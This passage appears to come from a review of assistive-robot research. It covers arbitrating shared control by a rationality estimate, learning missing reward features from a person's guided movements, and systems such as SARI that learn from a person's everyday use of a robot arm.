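where $t$ is the number of steps so far, $k$ is the number of directions in which the person can steer, and $E$ is how much worse her route is than the best route to that goal. Her share of control is 1 or $1/\hat{\beta}$, whichever is smaller. If she has steered in three directions for ten steps and $E$ is 3, then $\hat{\beta}$ is 5 and she has 20% of the control. If $E$ is 30, $\hat{\beta}$ is only 0.5 and she has all of it.

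In tests by experts, Zurek and colleagues' method left the person in full control when she headed for an unknown goal or poured out a cup, a skill the robot lacked. An earlier method pulled the arm towards a known goal near her path. In a study where non-experts steered the simulated arm, the new method did better than earlier ones on unfamiliar tasks and still performed well on familiar ones. But handing back control doesn't help someone who needs a robot because she can't scratch her own itch, and it does little for someone who asked a chat assistant to write a letter.

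An open question takes less effort to answer, so it suits an alarm that is often false. But the agent has to be able to change its hypotheses in response to the answer. If the woman says "I'd like z" and the assistant can only consider whether A or B would have said so, it will treat her answer as noise. Evidence from real users is limited. The closest comes from Xuan and colleagues, whose assistant adjusted to people's descriptions of what they had wanted instead. However, those people were reacting to illustrated scenes, and the assistant wasn't responding to an alarm.

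Robots can also learn a missing feature from a person. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the person guides the robot's arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for instance from right above a laptop to well away from it. The robot learns the feature from these movements and adds it to its reward function. This took less data than learning from demonstrations of the whole task, and the result generalized better. The researchers tested the method on a real arm and in a user study with a simulated one.

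*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) connects this method to the alarm, so that a robot asks for a new feature when its estimate of $\beta$ falls below a threshold. Its tests with expert teachers used 20 guided movements for each feature, and 40 for complicated ones, which is a lot to ask of a person after a false alarm. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) reports that, when features were missing, its own method did better than one that needs ten such movements for each missing feature, but a simulated person did the teaching.

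People also need to know what to teach. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a study in which a real robot arm asked for demonstrations after either performing the task as it had learned it so far or naming the feature it was unsure about. Naming the feature tells people directly what to show. But a robot can name only features it already has a description for, so a person who wants something else may learn more from watching it fail.

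A robot can learn from a person's ordinary use of it, so she doesn't have to teach it separately. *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes a robot arm that needs no list of tasks in advance. The first few times a person opens her fridge, she steers the arm herself. A learned discriminator then estimates whether her current movements resemble any earlier session. If they do, the robot imitates what she did before, and if they don't, it returns control to her. The researchers ran three user studies, including a pilot with one disabled person who regularly operates wheelchair-mounted arms. SARI matched existing methods on known tasks and did better on new ones.

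PALM also adapted to people's behaviour, but it recovered little of the reward it had lost with unfamiliar simulated people. Someone who steers an arm to her fridge shows SARI the movements it should later make. But the people in PALM's simulations only reacted to the robot's actions, so even a perfect prediction of their reactions would not have shown PALM how to help.
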